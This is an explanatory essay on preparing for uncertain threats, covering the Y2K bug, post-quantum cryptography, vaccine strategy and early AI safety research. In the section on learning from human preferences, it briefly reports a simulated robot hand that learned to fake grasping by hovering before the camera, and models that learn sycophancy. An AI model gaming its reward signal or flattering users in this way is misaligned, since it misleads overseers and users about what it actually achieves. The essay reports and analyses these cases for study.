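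Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Some American spy satellites stopped delivering usable pictures for a few days, and a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. Italy, Russia and South Korea, which critics said had spent far less than the United States or Britain, did not have obviously worse problems. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of the spending had been unnecessary, and that it would often have been cheaper to wait and repair whatever failed.

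Engineers who had worked on the repairs, such as Martyn Thomas in Britain, disagreed, because they had found and removed faults that would have done serious damage. They said the late starters did well because those countries generally relied less on old computer systems and could buy software that American companies had already corrected. If so, their experience doesn't show that the whole world could have spent so little.

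That reply is convincing for software that people buy, but weaker for programs that an organisation wrote for itself, because nobody else would have corrected them. A fair test would compare similar organisations that did and did not repair their own programs. Without that comparison, the good outcome could be because the repairs worked or because most of the faults were minor.

The sensible amount to spend also depends on what a failure costs. Suppose a firm has 1,000 programs, and checking and repairing them all would cost $2 million, or $2,000 each. If it does nothing, 100 programs will fail at an average cost of $5,000 each, so waiting costs $500,000 and is clearly cheaper. But if one of those failures would stop the factory for a month and cost $10 million, doing nothing is a bad mistake. The firm does best to spend $100,000 on checking and repairing the 50 programs it depends on most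 and leave the others until they fail. This works only if its programmers can cope with many failures in the same week, and they may not be able to when every firm has the same deadline.

Both sides could therefore be partly right. The threat was real and the repair worked, but a narrow measure can still be wasteful if people apply it everywhere instead of where failure would do the most harm.

### A defence against quantum computers

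Cryptographers have had much longer to prepare for quantum computers. When someone visits a bank's website, the visitor's computer and the bank's use public-key cryptography to agree on a secret key without having shared one before. The older methods are safe because nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to factor a very large number or solve a few related problems. In 1994, the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve these problems quickly. Cryptographers therefore knew which methods were at risk before anyone had built such a computer.

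In 2006, researchers held the first conference on post-quantum cryptography, meaning methods that should resist quantum computers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened a competition for new methods in 2016 and accepted 69 designs into the first round. NIST published its first three finished standards in August 2024, thirty years after Shor's discovery.

Cryptographers in the competition spent years trying to break each other's designs, which let them learn from failures before anyone depended on the results. In July 2022, NIST kept a design called SIKE for further study. Within a month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium published an attack that broke one version in about an hour on an ordinary computer. The main idea behind SIKE was then eleven years old, so surviving a decade of expert scrutiny is good but imperfect evidence that a method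 is safe. Nobody can yet test the surviving designs against a large quantum computer.

The least certain part is how soon such a machine could exist. In 2019, Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a common form of encryption would take 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, and about eight hours. In 2025, Gidney lowered the estimate to less than a million qubits and less than a week. Both figures were far beyond any machine that existed at the time. Most of the reduction came from better methods rather than better hardware, so the threat can come closer even if nobody builds a larger machine. If the largest machine had 1,000 qubits and this number doubled every two years, reaching 20 million would take about 29 years, but reaching a million would take only about 20.

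### Mosca's inequality

An organisation can't wait until the machine exists, because someone may be storing its encrypted messages now in order to read them later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca put the problem in a simple form. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the number of years that it will take to move to new encryption, and z the number of years until a capable quantum computer exists. The organisation is already late if

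x + y > z

Suppose the move takes eight years and the machine is fifteen years away.

| Data | Years it must stay secret (x) | Years to migrate (y) | Total | Compared with fifteen years (z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment card details | 3 | 8 | 11 | Four years to spare |
| A company's long-term plans | 10 | 8 | 18 | Three years late |
| Medical records | 30 | 8 | 38 | Twenty-three years late |

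Being three years late means that anything the company sends between years five and eight will become readable while it should still be secret. Finishing the move in five years would solve this. The hospital is in a worse position, because even a record it sent yesterday must stay secret for more than fifteen years. Faster migration would protect future records but not those that someone has already copied.

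The inequality uses a single number for z, but z is uncertain. If there is a 10% chance that the machine arrives within ten years, the bank with four years to spare has at least a 10% chance of protecting some of its card details too late. That risk may be tolerable for cards, which a bank can cancel, but not for the names of a government's informants. An organisation therefore does better to move its most sensitive and long-lived data first.

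Moving to post-quantum cryptography takes years, partly because the steps have to happen in order. Standards have to come before software, and software before the certificates and equipment that use it. Some of that equipment is in cars or satellites, which are hard to update. In 2022, the United States set a goal of moving most government systems by 2035. Web traffic has moved faster. In late 2025, Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, reported that more than half of the connections people made through it used post-quantum key exchange. The digital signatures that prove who sent a message or wrote a piece of software are further behind. In 2026, most organisations still have much of this work to do.

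### Several families of algorithms

Post-quantum cryptography is a narrow measure, since it would have little value if nobody ever built a large quantum computer. But NIST chose methods that rely on different kinds of mathematics. Two of its first three standards depend on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The third, for signatures, depends on hash functions, which turn any message into a short, scrambled string. In 2025, NIST also chose a backup encryption method based on error-correcting codes. The attack on SIKE did not affect any of these methods because SIKE used a different kind of mathematics.

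Suppose each of two families has a 10% chance of failing within twenty years. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1%. If there is also a 2% chance that a single discovery breaks both, the chance of losing both rises to about 3%. The second family still removes most of the risk, though less than it would if the failures were independent.

A backup is also useful only to organisations that can switch to it quickly, so many security experts recommend building systems in which the encryption method is easy to replace. This helps whether the danger comes from a quantum computer or from a clever attack run on an ordinary computer. Switching does not protect messages that somebody has already stored, but a sender can guard against this in advance by encrypting with an old method and a new one together, so that an attacker has to break both.

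### Why newer threats are harder

People could test their defences against all three of these threats before they needed them. Astronomers checked new sightings against their catalogue, firms set their computer clocks forward, and cryptographers attacked one another's designs. They also had clear goals, such as finding 90% of the large asteroids or having a payroll program that still worked in January. Narrow measures seem to work better under these conditions, though the evidence differs between the cases. Anyone with a good telescope could check how much DART had moved an asteroid, while people still dispute the value of much of the spending on the year 2000 bug.

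Planners may have none of these tests for an unfamiliar threat, and they are less likely to have foreseen its form. The three cases are also a favourable sample, because people tend to call a threat well understood only after the research has gone well. Asteroids are unusually simple partly because they don't adapt to our defences, while an enemy or an evolving germ might.

None of these threats was well understood from the start. Scientists began to take asteroids seriously as a cause of mass extinction only around 1980, when Luis Alvarez and his colleagues proposed that one had killed the dinosaurs. Cryptographers did not know which of their methods quantum computers would break until 1994, when Peter Shor published his algorithm. A planner who faces an unfamiliar threat may therefore do best to fund research that could make it measurable before deciding on a specific defence.

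## Vaccines: one disease or many

Germs adapt, unlike asteroids, and vaccines are among the best defences against them. Vaccines also make it easier to compare narrow and broad measures, because governments have tried both in the same field. They have bought a vaccine against a single strain of influenza, funded research that applies to a whole family of viruses, and developed methods that could produce a vaccine against almost any virus.

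### A pandemic that never came

In February 1976, scientists identified an unfamiliar influenza virus in recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. It resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, which had killed tens of millions of people. *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics* reports that the virus infected about 200 recruits and that most cases were mild, with one or two deaths. But people under 50 had no antibodies to it, so it seemed able to spread widely.

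David Sencer, head of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), proposed vaccinating the whole American population against swine flu, and President Gerald Ford announced the programme in March 1976. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) reports that it reached 45 million people in ten weeks that autumn. By December there was still no sign of the virus spreading, but doctors had found more cases than expected of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis or death. The government stopped the programme on 16 December. Later studies estimated roughly one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 450 cases.

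The best-known criticism comes from Neustadt and Fineberg, in *The Swine Flu Affair*, a study for Joseph Califano, the next health secretary. In its chapter *Reflections*, they argue that Sencer had combined the decision to manufacture the vaccine with the decision to vaccinate, though the two had different deadlines. Manufacture was urgent because companies grew the vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters, after which they could not have resumed production for several months. But the government could have stored the vaccine and begun using it only after a second outbreak of a size it had announced in advance. One member of the advisory committee had wanted to stockpile it.

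Neustadt and Fineberg also thought the advisers had reasoned too simply. One adviser, Stallones, described their thinking as a grid with four squares, for a pandemic or no pandemic, with or without a vaccination programme. They saw avoidable harm only in the square with a pandemic and no programme. In fact the programme went ahead and no pandemic came, and their reasoning had left out any harm from vaccinating people in that case.

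If we count only deaths, though, the case for vaccinating at once is stronger than the programme's reputation suggests. Suppose that 5% of the 450 cases were fatal, or about 23 deaths, and that waiting for a second outbreak would have led to 10,000 more deaths in a pandemic. Vaccinating at once would then save lives on average if the chance of a pandemic was above 0.23%. Nearly everyone Sencer consulted thought a pandemic less likely than not, but a chance below 50% can still be far above 0.23%.

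The 10,000 figure is the weak point in this sum. Some state officials who doubted the programme later told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and vaccinated within two months if the virus had reappeared. If so, waiting would have led to far fewer deaths. But nobody tested this claim, and even after months of preparation, the actual programme took ten weeks to vaccinate about a fifth of the population. The sum also leaves out the programme's $137 million cost and the damage to public trust. In addition, the chance of a pandemic fell as the months passed without a second outbreak.

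The World Health Organization (WHO) had recommended waiting. *WHO Knows Best?* (Dehner, 2010) found that it did so because of the limits on what its member states could do, although in hindsight the decision looks like better judgement. Most countries could not have vaccinated everyone even if they had wanted to.

### Smallpox vaccine against mpox

WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, but some governments kept vaccine in case someone released the virus deliberately. This measure was aimed at one threat, and so far nobody has released the virus. But the vaccine was useful when mpox, a related disease, spread around the world in 2022.

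Scientists could have foreseen this benefit. In the early 1980s, researchers in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo followed 2,510 contacts of mpox patients. According to *Monkeypox Virus*, about 10% of household contacts without a smallpox vaccination scar caught the disease, compared with 1.5% of those with one, an 85% lower risk. In 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved JYNNEOS, a newer and safer smallpox vaccine, for both smallpox and mpox. The evidence for JYNNEOS itself was thinner. *Effectiveness of JYNNEOS Vaccine Against Diagnosed Mpox Infection* (Rosenberg, Dorabawila and colleagues, 2023) notes that it came only from animals and from measurements of people's immune responses.

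*Predicting vaccine effectiveness for mpox* later combined the results of several studies. Effectiveness here means the percentage by which vaccination lowers the risk of mpox.

| Vaccination | Best estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Older smallpox vaccine | 74% | 49–86% |
| One dose of JYNNEOS | 74% | 50–84% |
| Two doses of JYNNEOS | 82% | 65–89% |

These figures come from comparing people who chose to be vaccinated with people who didn't, so differences in behaviour may have affected the results. It is also unclear how much the vaccine prevents infection, rather than only illness. *Extensive cryptic circulation sustains mpox among men who have sex with men*, from 2026, estimates 72% effectiveness against diagnosed mpox and 53% against infection, but the range for infection runs from well below zero to 92%. If vaccinated people still catch the virus without noticing, the vaccine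 protects them from illness but may do less to stop an outbreak.

The larger problem in 2022 was supply. The United States had once held about 20 million doses of JYNNEOS but had let nearly all of them expire, and its stockpile had only about 2,400 usable doses when the outbreak began. Several hundred thousand more were in Denmark, at a plant that American inspectors had not yet approved. The government also had more than 100 million doses of an older vaccine. That vaccine contains a live virus that can multiply in the body, which makes it dangerous for people with weak immune systems, and many of those most at risk from mpox had HIV.

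On 9 August, the FDA allowed vaccinators to inject a fifth of the usual dose into the skin instead of a full dose under it (Payne, Ray and colleagues, 2022, *Reduced Risk for Mpox After Receipt of 1 or 2 Doses*). Delaying second doses is another way to stretch a small supply. By the estimates in the table, using a million full doses to give one each to a million people would be about as good as fully protecting 740,000 of them, while giving two each to half a million people would be about as good as fully protecting 410,000. This comparison ignores how long protection lasts, but early in an outbreak speed probably matters more.

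Smallpox vaccine therefore passes the weak version of Grace's test, since it had some value without the feared attack. It is less clear whether it passes the strict version, because a government preparing only for mpox would have been unlikely to buy 100 million doses of a vaccine that many of the people at risk could not safely use.

### From MERS to a COVID-19 vaccine

Research on MERS, a disease people catch mainly from camels, had another kind of wider benefit. Doctors first identified MERS in 2012, and it has killed about a third of people with confirmed infections. It is caused by a coronavirus, which enters cells using a surface protein called the spike.

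The spike changes shape as it enters a cell, and many of the most useful antibodies recognise only its earlier shape. On its own, the protein easily flips into the later shape, so a vaccine made from it can train the immune system to recognise the wrong one. In 2017, a team that included Barney Graham of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the structural biologist Jason McLellan replaced two of the spike's amino acids with proline, a stiffer one, which held the protein in its earlier shape. The team tried the same change in the spikes of SARS and a coronavirus that causes colds, and presented it as a method for coronaviruses in general.

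Messenger RNA, or mRNA, is useful against a much wider range of viruses. It carries the instructions cells follow to make proteins. An mRNA vaccine delivers the instructions for one piece of a virus, and the recipient's cells make that piece. A factory can produce RNA for different viruses with the same equipment and almost the same process, without growing each virus in eggs or cells. By 2020, the American company Moderna had tested several mRNA vaccines in people, though no country had yet approved one.

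The table shows how both kinds of work helped Moderna and NIH reach a first trial.

| Date in 2020 | Step | How earlier work helped |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Scientists in China publish the genetic sequence of the new virus | Not at all |
| 13 January | NIH and Moderna settle on a design | They copy the two changes from the MERS spike |
| 7 February | Moderna finishes the first batch for the trial | It uses the same process as for its other mRNA vaccines |
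| 4 March | The FDA lets the trial go ahead | It has safety data from earlier mRNA vaccines and animal results from a MERS vaccine |
| 16 March | The first volunteer receives a dose | NIH already has a network of trial sites |

The later steps took much longer. Moderna's main trial began on 27 July with about 30,000 people. Half received a placebo, and researchers had to wait until enough volunteers caught COVID-19 in everyday life to compare the two groups. The first results came in November after 95 cases, 90 of them in the placebo group. The FDA authorised the vaccine on 18 December.

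Only 65 of the 342 days between the sequence and the authorisation came before the first trial. Even if the design and first batch had taken no time, the vaccine would still have taken about nine months. Those nine months were short by ordinary standards, mostly because the American government paid companies to expand production before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and because the disease was so common that the trials produced results quickly.

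The MERS research and mRNA may also have saved less time before the trial than it appears. The Chinese company CanSino used neither mRNA nor the stabilised spike, yet its vaccine entered a first trial in Wuhan in the same week as Moderna's. Oxford University's vaccine, which also used an unmodified spike, followed in April.

The bigger gain may have been in how well the vaccine worked. Two doses of Moderna's vaccine prevented about 94% of symptomatic cases in its main trial, while one dose of CanSino's prevented about 58%, though the trials took place in different countries and at different times. CureVac's vaccine also combined mRNA with the stabilised spike, but it prevented only 48%. Its low dose, the chemistry of its RNA and the spread of new variants could all have contributed. MERS research and mRNA clearly helped, but they were not enough on their own to produce a good vaccine, and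 the world would have had some vaccine without them.

### One member of each virus family

The MERS team studied one disease, but its method also worked on related viruses. In 2018, Graham and his NIH colleague Nancy Sullivan proposed doing this deliberately for the roughly 25 families of viruses known to infect people. Researchers would choose a prototype virus from each family, work out the structure of its surface proteins, and find the parts that antibodies should target. They would then test a vaccine in animals and in a small human trial. If a relative of the prototype later caused an outbreak, they could adapt the design instead of starting again.

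Developing a vaccine for one virus from each family costs much less than developing one for every dangerous virus. In 2018, Dimitrios Gouglas and colleagues estimated that taking at least one vaccine for each of 11 epidemic diseases through early human trials would cost at least $2.8 billion to $3.7 billion, allowing for failures, or about $250 million to $340 million per disease. At that cost per disease, one prototype vaccine for each of 25 families would cost about $6 billion to $8 billion. If each family had ten dangerous viruses, covering them all separately would cost ten times as much.

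How much work a prototype vaccine saves depends on how much the viruses in its family have in common. The same vaccine works against smallpox and mpox. For coronaviruses, researchers could reuse an earlier design but still had to make and test a new vaccine. The four types of dengue virus are close relatives, yet antibodies against one can make a later infection with another more severe. Four decades of research on HIV have not produced a vaccine, so a prototype in that family would give researchers little to reuse against related viruses.

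The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international partnership founded in 2017, is a major funder of this work. It wants to spend $3.6 billion on its next programme and has secured $1.1 billion of that. It plans to spend 60% of its programme funding on vaccines and virus families and 15% on methods such as mRNA, a mix of narrow and broader measures.

### A vaccine in 100 days

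In 2021, CEPI set a goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. By its count, the first COVID-19 vaccine took 326 days. Governments and companies have since adopted the goal for tests and treatments too. A January 2026 progress report concluded that the goal was "not yet achievable in many areas" and that investment was falling, according to Pasteur Network's *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (2026).

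Four months later, an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus in the Democratic Republic of the Congo tested the goal. Bundibugyo is a rare relative of Zaire ebolavirus, the cause of most Ebola outbreaks, and had killed about 30–50% of patients in the past. Scientists had known about the virus since 2007, but when the outbreak began, no vaccine designed for it had entered human trials (CEPI, 2026).

On 25 August, 100 days after WHO declared an international emergency, two vaccines were in first-stage trials. CEPI's *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026) says that volunteers received the first doses of Oxford's vaccine within 12 weeks and of Moderna's within 13. Vaccines of Oxford's type took about twice as long to reach this point in the 2014–2016 Ebola outbreak. This was progress towards a safe, effective and accessible vaccine, but nobody yet knew whether either candidate worked.

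Manufacturing was no longer the main obstacle. Reuters' *UK begins first human trial of Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine* (2026) reported in July that the Serum Institute of India had made about 620,000 doses of the Oxford vaccine within two weeks. But a trial of whether the vaccine prevents the disease did not begin until 30 November, 197 days after the declaration. By then there had been over 12,100 confirmed cases and nearly 6,000 deaths, according to allAfrica's *First Vaccine Designed for Bundibugyo Ebolavirus Begins Efficacy Testing in DRC* (2026).

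Years of work on other Ebola viruses had left useful designs, blood samples from survivors and laboratory tests. CEPI sees this as the practical argument for preparing by virus family, although it was also appealing for money for such work. By its own account, researchers had samples and chemicals but could not use them promptly, because they first had to arrange transport and agreements for moving samples across borders. They also had little data on how the fast vaccine methods performed against Bundibugyo. Violence in the region made treatment and contact tracing harder.

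Ervebo, the existing vaccine against Zaire ebolavirus, might also protect against Bundibugyo. Laboratory and animal tests suggest some cross-protection, according to AP's *First vaccine designed to protect against a rare virus that causes Ebola* (2026). Congo received 20,000 doses for a trial, which began in October, and 50,000 for health workers. If Ervebo works against Bundibugyo, a stockpiled vaccine made for one virus will again have helped against a related one, as smallpox vaccine did against mpox.

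In hindsight, developing a vaccine specifically for Bundibugyo before the outbreak would have been a bargain. CEPI has promised up to $58.5 million for Moderna's candidate and initially up to $8.6 million for Oxford's, or about $67 million in total, while health agencies have asked for $518 million to respond to the outbreak. But Bundibugyo had caused only two known outbreaks before, and a planner could not have known it would be next. If 50 other viruses had looked equally worrying, spending the same on each would have cost more than $3 billion.

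A cheaper option existed between those two. Only a handful of viruses in the Ebola family are known to make people ill, so after developing a vaccine for Zaire, researchers could have taken candidates for the others through a first trial. This would have cost a few hundred million dollars at most by the same figures, and it would have revealed many of the missing tests and agreements before anyone needed them. Testing whether the vaccine prevents disease would still have had to wait for an outbreak.

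### The American cancellation of mRNA projects

Methods such as mRNA can be used to make vaccines against more than one family of viruses, but someone still has to pay to keep them ready. In August 2025, the US Department of Health and Human Services cancelled 22 mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million, mostly for respiratory diseases such as influenza and COVID-19. Undark's *Under Trump, mRNA Skepticism Threatens a Promising Technology* (2026) notes that in May the department had cancelled a $766 million contract with Moderna for bird flu and other vaccines.

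Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said mRNA vaccines did not protect effectively against infections like COVID-19 and influenza, and that their risks outweighed their benefits. He also claimed they could encourage mutations and prolong pandemics, according to *Ministar zdravstva Kenedi ukinuo finansiranje za razvoj mRNA vakcine* in the Bosnian-language Avaz.

Kennedy had a point about infection, because protection against catching COVID-19 faded within months as the virus changed. But protection against severe illness lasted longer, and it saved most of the lives. His claim about mutations is weaker. Viruses mutate whether or not people are vaccinated, and several major COVID-19 variants appeared in 2020, before vaccination was widespread enough to explain them.

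Kennedy said that the money would go to "safer, broader vaccine platforms" that keep working as viruses mutate. "Broader" can mean a single vaccine that protects against many strains, or a single method that lets a company make many different vaccines quickly. Kennedy wanted the first, while mRNA's supporters mainly value the second. A vaccine that already worked against every strain of influenza would be better than a fast way to make a new one, since nobody would have to wait for it. But researchers have sought such a vaccine for decades, and it would not protect against a coronavirus. The two approaches are compatible, since researchers could also use mRNA to make a vaccine against many strains.

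In February 2026, the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, gave a different reason. BioSpace's *FDA’s Makary Backs mRNA Vaccines* (2026) reports that he believed in the technology but thought companies that had earned over $50 billion from it could pay for their own research. This argument depends on whether companies would fund the research without public money. It is reasonable for seasonal influenza, where companies can expect customers every year, but much less convincing for a virus that may never spread. Moderna's chief executive said in January that the company did not plan to invest in new late-stage vaccine trials, and Drew Weissman, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on mRNA, told Undark that private money had filled very little of the gap.

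That same February, the FDA refused to review Moderna's mRNA influenza vaccine, then changed its mind a week later. Vinay Prasad, a senior official, had overruled the agency's reviewers to refuse the application, according to KFF Health News' *Refusal To Review Moderna Flu Vaccine Application Came From FDA's Prasad* (2026). In June, Alvarado (2026) reported in *FDA staff scrutinizes evidence supporting Moderna's flu vaccine* that FDA scientists had pointed out shortcomings in the data. An advisory panel still supported the vaccine unanimously, and the FDA had approved it by mid-August. Pecci (2026) warns in *FDA nod is just the first hurdle* that the timing of strain selection could limit the vaccine's benefits. Officials choose the strains for each winter's vaccine months ahead, so a company that can make vaccine faster gains little unless officials can also choose the strains later.

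Some mRNA work continued after the cancellation. CEPI paid for Moderna's Bundibugyo vaccine, which entered trials in Canada in August and in Uganda in November, according to allAfrica's *Uganda Launches Africa's First MMA Ebola Vaccine Trial Amid Outbreak* (2026). CEPI also gave Moderna $54 million for its bird flu vaccine, far less than the cancelled contract. Oxford's method, which uses a harmless virus to deliver the instructions, was slightly faster than mRNA against Bundibugyo. Losing one method would therefore be less serious if others were ready, but CEPI warns that not all of them are.

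### How wide to aim

Whether a virus family is the best target depends on how well planners can guess which virus will come and on how often a design for one virus works on its relatives. A simple model with invented figures shows how much each matters.

Suppose there are 25 virus families with ten dangerous members each, and a planner has $3 billion. Developing and storing a finished vaccine against one virus costs $300 million, and so does preparing a prototype for one family, so the planner can afford ten of either. A finished vaccine prevents 80% of deaths if its virus causes an outbreak. A prototype prevents 40% if a virus from its family does, because people have to wait for the new vaccine, and there is a 60% chance that the design carries over. The planner could instead spend everything on general measures such as hospital ventilation, which prevent 5% of deaths from any virus.

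The table shows the share of deaths each option prevents on average. In the second column of results, the planner has identified ten viruses, each from a different family, that together account for 30% of the danger.

| Option | All 250 viruses equally dangerous | Ten viruses account for 30% of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Ten finished vaccines | 3.2% | 24% |
| Ten family prototypes | 9.6% | 13.5% |
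| General measures | 5% | 5% |

In the model, prototype vaccines are best if nobody can predict which virus will come, but finished vaccines against ten chosen viruses are better once those viruses account for more than about 14% of the danger. Forecasters don't need to be very accurate to choose ten that meet this threshold. This is one reason to keep making vaccines against known deadly viruses such as Zaire ebolavirus, even though the same approach left Congo unprepared for Bundibugyo. The model also omits the everyday benefits of general measures, so it understates their value.

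The middle level also loses its advantage if designs carry over to related viruses less often. If the chance of this were 30% instead of 60%, ten prototypes would prevent only 4.8% of deaths when all the viruses were equally dangerous, slightly less than the general measures would. Researchers can estimate this chance before an epidemic by applying a prototype's design to several related viruses and testing the results in animals, starting with the families where they know least about how similar the members are.

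## Preparing for advanced AI

Vaccine researchers can often practise on related viruses, but people who worried about advanced AI in the early 2010s had nothing similar to study. Berger's doubts about early action, Grace's case studies and Ord's advice on timing all partly concerned what to do in that position. Enough has happened since to test some of their reasoning.

### Ord's advice after twelve years

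In 2014, Ord advised building general capacity first, relying on median expert forecasts of 2040 to 2050 for roughly human-level AI. Progress was much faster than many people expected. In 2019, a leading language model could do only programming tasks that take a person a few seconds. By the end of 2025, the best systems could complete about half of the tasks that take a person a few hours. In May 2026, the research organisation METR estimated that task length at 16 hours or more for one model, as far as its tests can reliably measure. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average forecast of the time left until human-level AI fell from about 50 years to about five within a five-year period.

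Even so, Ord's own forecast is close to the date he started from. In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), he gave a median of 2038 for AI that was doubling the speed of scientific progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. This is a different milestone from "roughly human-level", so the dates aren't strictly comparable. He also gave a 10% chance that such AI arrives within three years and a 10% chance that it takes more than a century. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, has a median of 2030 for AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental work. Measured from 2014, half of the lead time has passed by Ord's median and three quarters by Kokotajlo's.

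The 2014 premise may therefore prove roughly right as a median. Planning around a median was the weaker part of the advice, because a threat with a median arrival date of 2040 can still have a serious chance of arriving by 2030. Ord now recommends planning for the whole range of possible dates, and thinks governments do far too little to prepare for an early arrival.

He also worries about the opposite mistake among people who already work on AI risk. He once decided against writing another book because AI seemed too close. But a book takes about five years to have an effect, and he gives a one in five chance that transformative AI comes sooner, so the book would keep 80% of its expected value. The 20% loss is small if the book would do several times as much good as his next best option.

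Ord also views early direct work more favourably than he did in 2014. Like Cotton-Barratt, he now points out that such work is more valuable while the field is still neglected. He thinks this benefit sometimes matters more than the chance that a slow project finishes too late.

Ord's best evidence for general capacity comes from movements and fields that grew. Giving What We Can, which he and the philosopher William MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage donations to effective charities, has more than 10,000 members. About ten years ago, Ord didn't know what Allan Dafoe meant by "AI governance", a field that now has hundreds of practitioners. These results are impressive, but Ord chose successes he had seen up close, and a fair test would also count the movements that stalled.

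The EA Forum's 2026 discussion of Ord's Global Priorities Project essay was too small to test his advice. One reader called the past decade "a pretty marked success", but thought the movement still lacked enough talent and power and had several times drawn resources away from efforts that were growing well. Another wanted more investment in community growth. A third thought that people who expect AI soon had too much influence on the debate. Nobody compared what general and specific work had achieved, which would be necessary to judge Ord's advice.

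### MIRI's mathematics

MIRI had done nearly the reverse of what Ord recommended when it moved its main effort from strategy to technical research at the beginning of 2013. It had previously spent years partly on building a community. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is a transcript in which MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its then director Luke Muehlhauser explain this choice to three sceptics.

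Yudkowsky hoped that a project would make its AI system safe from the ground up, and he wanted to gather people who could solve the theoretical problems first. He did not expect to hand safety results, thirty years later, to a project that was about to destroy the world. He worried most about a system that could rewrite its own code, because one bad change might permanently alter its goals. MIRI therefore studied, among other things, how a system could reason reliably about itself. Paul Christiano, then a young researcher, was developing a way to do some of this with probabilities.

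Muehlhauser gave several reasons for starting so early. He thought nobody else would do the work, and he expected researchers to learn things about the problem that they could not learn "from a philosopher's chair". He also said that technical problems attracted very able people and that academics took them more seriously than strategy. All but the first of these reasons fit the exceptions Ord later made to his own advice, because they are about setting a course and attracting people.

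The sceptics doubted that the work would fit the AI people actually built. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, wasn't convinced that safety had to be built in from the start, or that mathematicians had the best skills for the job. Dario Amodei asked why it would be dangerous to use a vision system whose inner workings nobody could understand.

Muehlhauser thought that the easiest route to advanced AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". This was a good forecast, as companies went on to build large neural networks whose workings even their designers only partly understand. But MIRI considered such systems very hard to make safe, so it prepared for a different kind, which somebody would have to choose to build instead. A narrow measure can fail this way even if the people behind it foresee the threat quite well.

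MIRI's best-known mathematical result, from 2016, is a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. It contributes to logic whether or not AI is dangerous, but no leading company appears to build its systems on it. In 2017, MIRI began another line of research, which it kept mostly private. Nate Soares, who had succeeded Muehlhauser, wrote in December 2020 that this research had largely failed, because he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. In early 2024, MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication first because it thought research was very unlikely to solve the problem in time.

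The nearsightedness Ord describes could explain this outcome, because MIRI's researchers were working on systems that did not yet exist. MIRI blames the difficulty of the problem and the shortage of time. If that is right, starting later would have made things worse. The outcome fits both explanations, and nobody else has solved the problem MIRI set itself. The research had little direct effect on the AI systems of 2026, but MIRI may have done more good by drawing people into the field. Christiano is one example, although he might well have taken up the subject anyway.

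### Learning from human preferences

In 2017, Christiano, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training an AI system when nobody can write down exactly what it should do. For example, it is hard to define a good backflip in a formula, but easy to recognise one. The method works in four steps:

1. A simulated robot tries some movements, at first almost at random.
2. A person watches two clips, each a second or two long, and picks the one that looks more like a backflip.
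3. A second program learns to predict which clips the person will prefer.
4. The robot practises movements that the second program scores highly, and the person compares new clips.

The robot learned a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make. The researchers also saw a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learn instead to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it.

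Christiano worked on this partly for safety. He thought the simplest plausible way to make AI do what people want was to have people rate its actions and train it to take the ones they rated highly. He expected this to become difficult once people could no longer judge the actions well, but he wanted to get the basic version working before he tackled the harder one.

In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a language model trained on human preferences to those of an ordinary model more than 100 times larger. Later that year, OpenAI used the same approach for ChatGPT, and it is now standard for commercial chatbots.

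By this measure, it is the most successful piece of early safety research so far. It also passes the strict version of Grace's test, because companies would pay for it even if AI posed no danger to humanity. The researchers had the feedback that Berger thought such efforts would lack, because they worked on existing neural networks and could see within hours whether an idea helped. Whether the work was early depends on the forecast. It came 21 years before Ord's median date but only 13 years before Kokotajlo's, and AI Impacts' standard requires fifteen.

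Critics object that the method helped turn language models into popular products, which brought in money and competitors and so may have left less time to solve the harder safety problems.

Christiano replied in January 2023 that the effect on the pace of AI had been small. He argued that companies could have made nearly as good a product by training models to imitate examples of good answers, and that the more important the method became, the more certain it was that somebody else would have developed it. If safety researchers had held it back, people might have underestimated AI for longer, then made faster and more abrupt progress once they noticed. He added that progress with the method was not automatically progress on safety.

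This is a fairly convincing answer to the claim that the research did great harm, but it also reduces the credit the research deserves. If companies would have developed the method a year later anyway, the products and the safety research that depends on them both arrived about a year earlier because of the 2017 work. Whether that was good depends on which of the two gained more from the extra year, and nobody has measured that.

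The flaw seen in the robot hand also persists. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so a model that learns from their preferences can learn to flatter them. Researchers call this sycophancy and are still trying to train it out.

### Is the work easier once the systems exist?

Many researchers have expected safety work to become easier as AI improves. In early 2020, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah summarised conversations that AI Impacts had held with four optimists, including himself. The economist Robin Hanson thought perhaps a hundred people should work on the problem, and everyone else should save their effort until there was a concrete design to study. The AI researcher Adam Gleave expected better techniques to become available closer to the time, and gave only about a 10% chance that the problem was as hard as a caricature of MIRI's view would suggest. Shah thought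 problems would show up in advance and researchers would fix them, because nobody wants a dangerous system.

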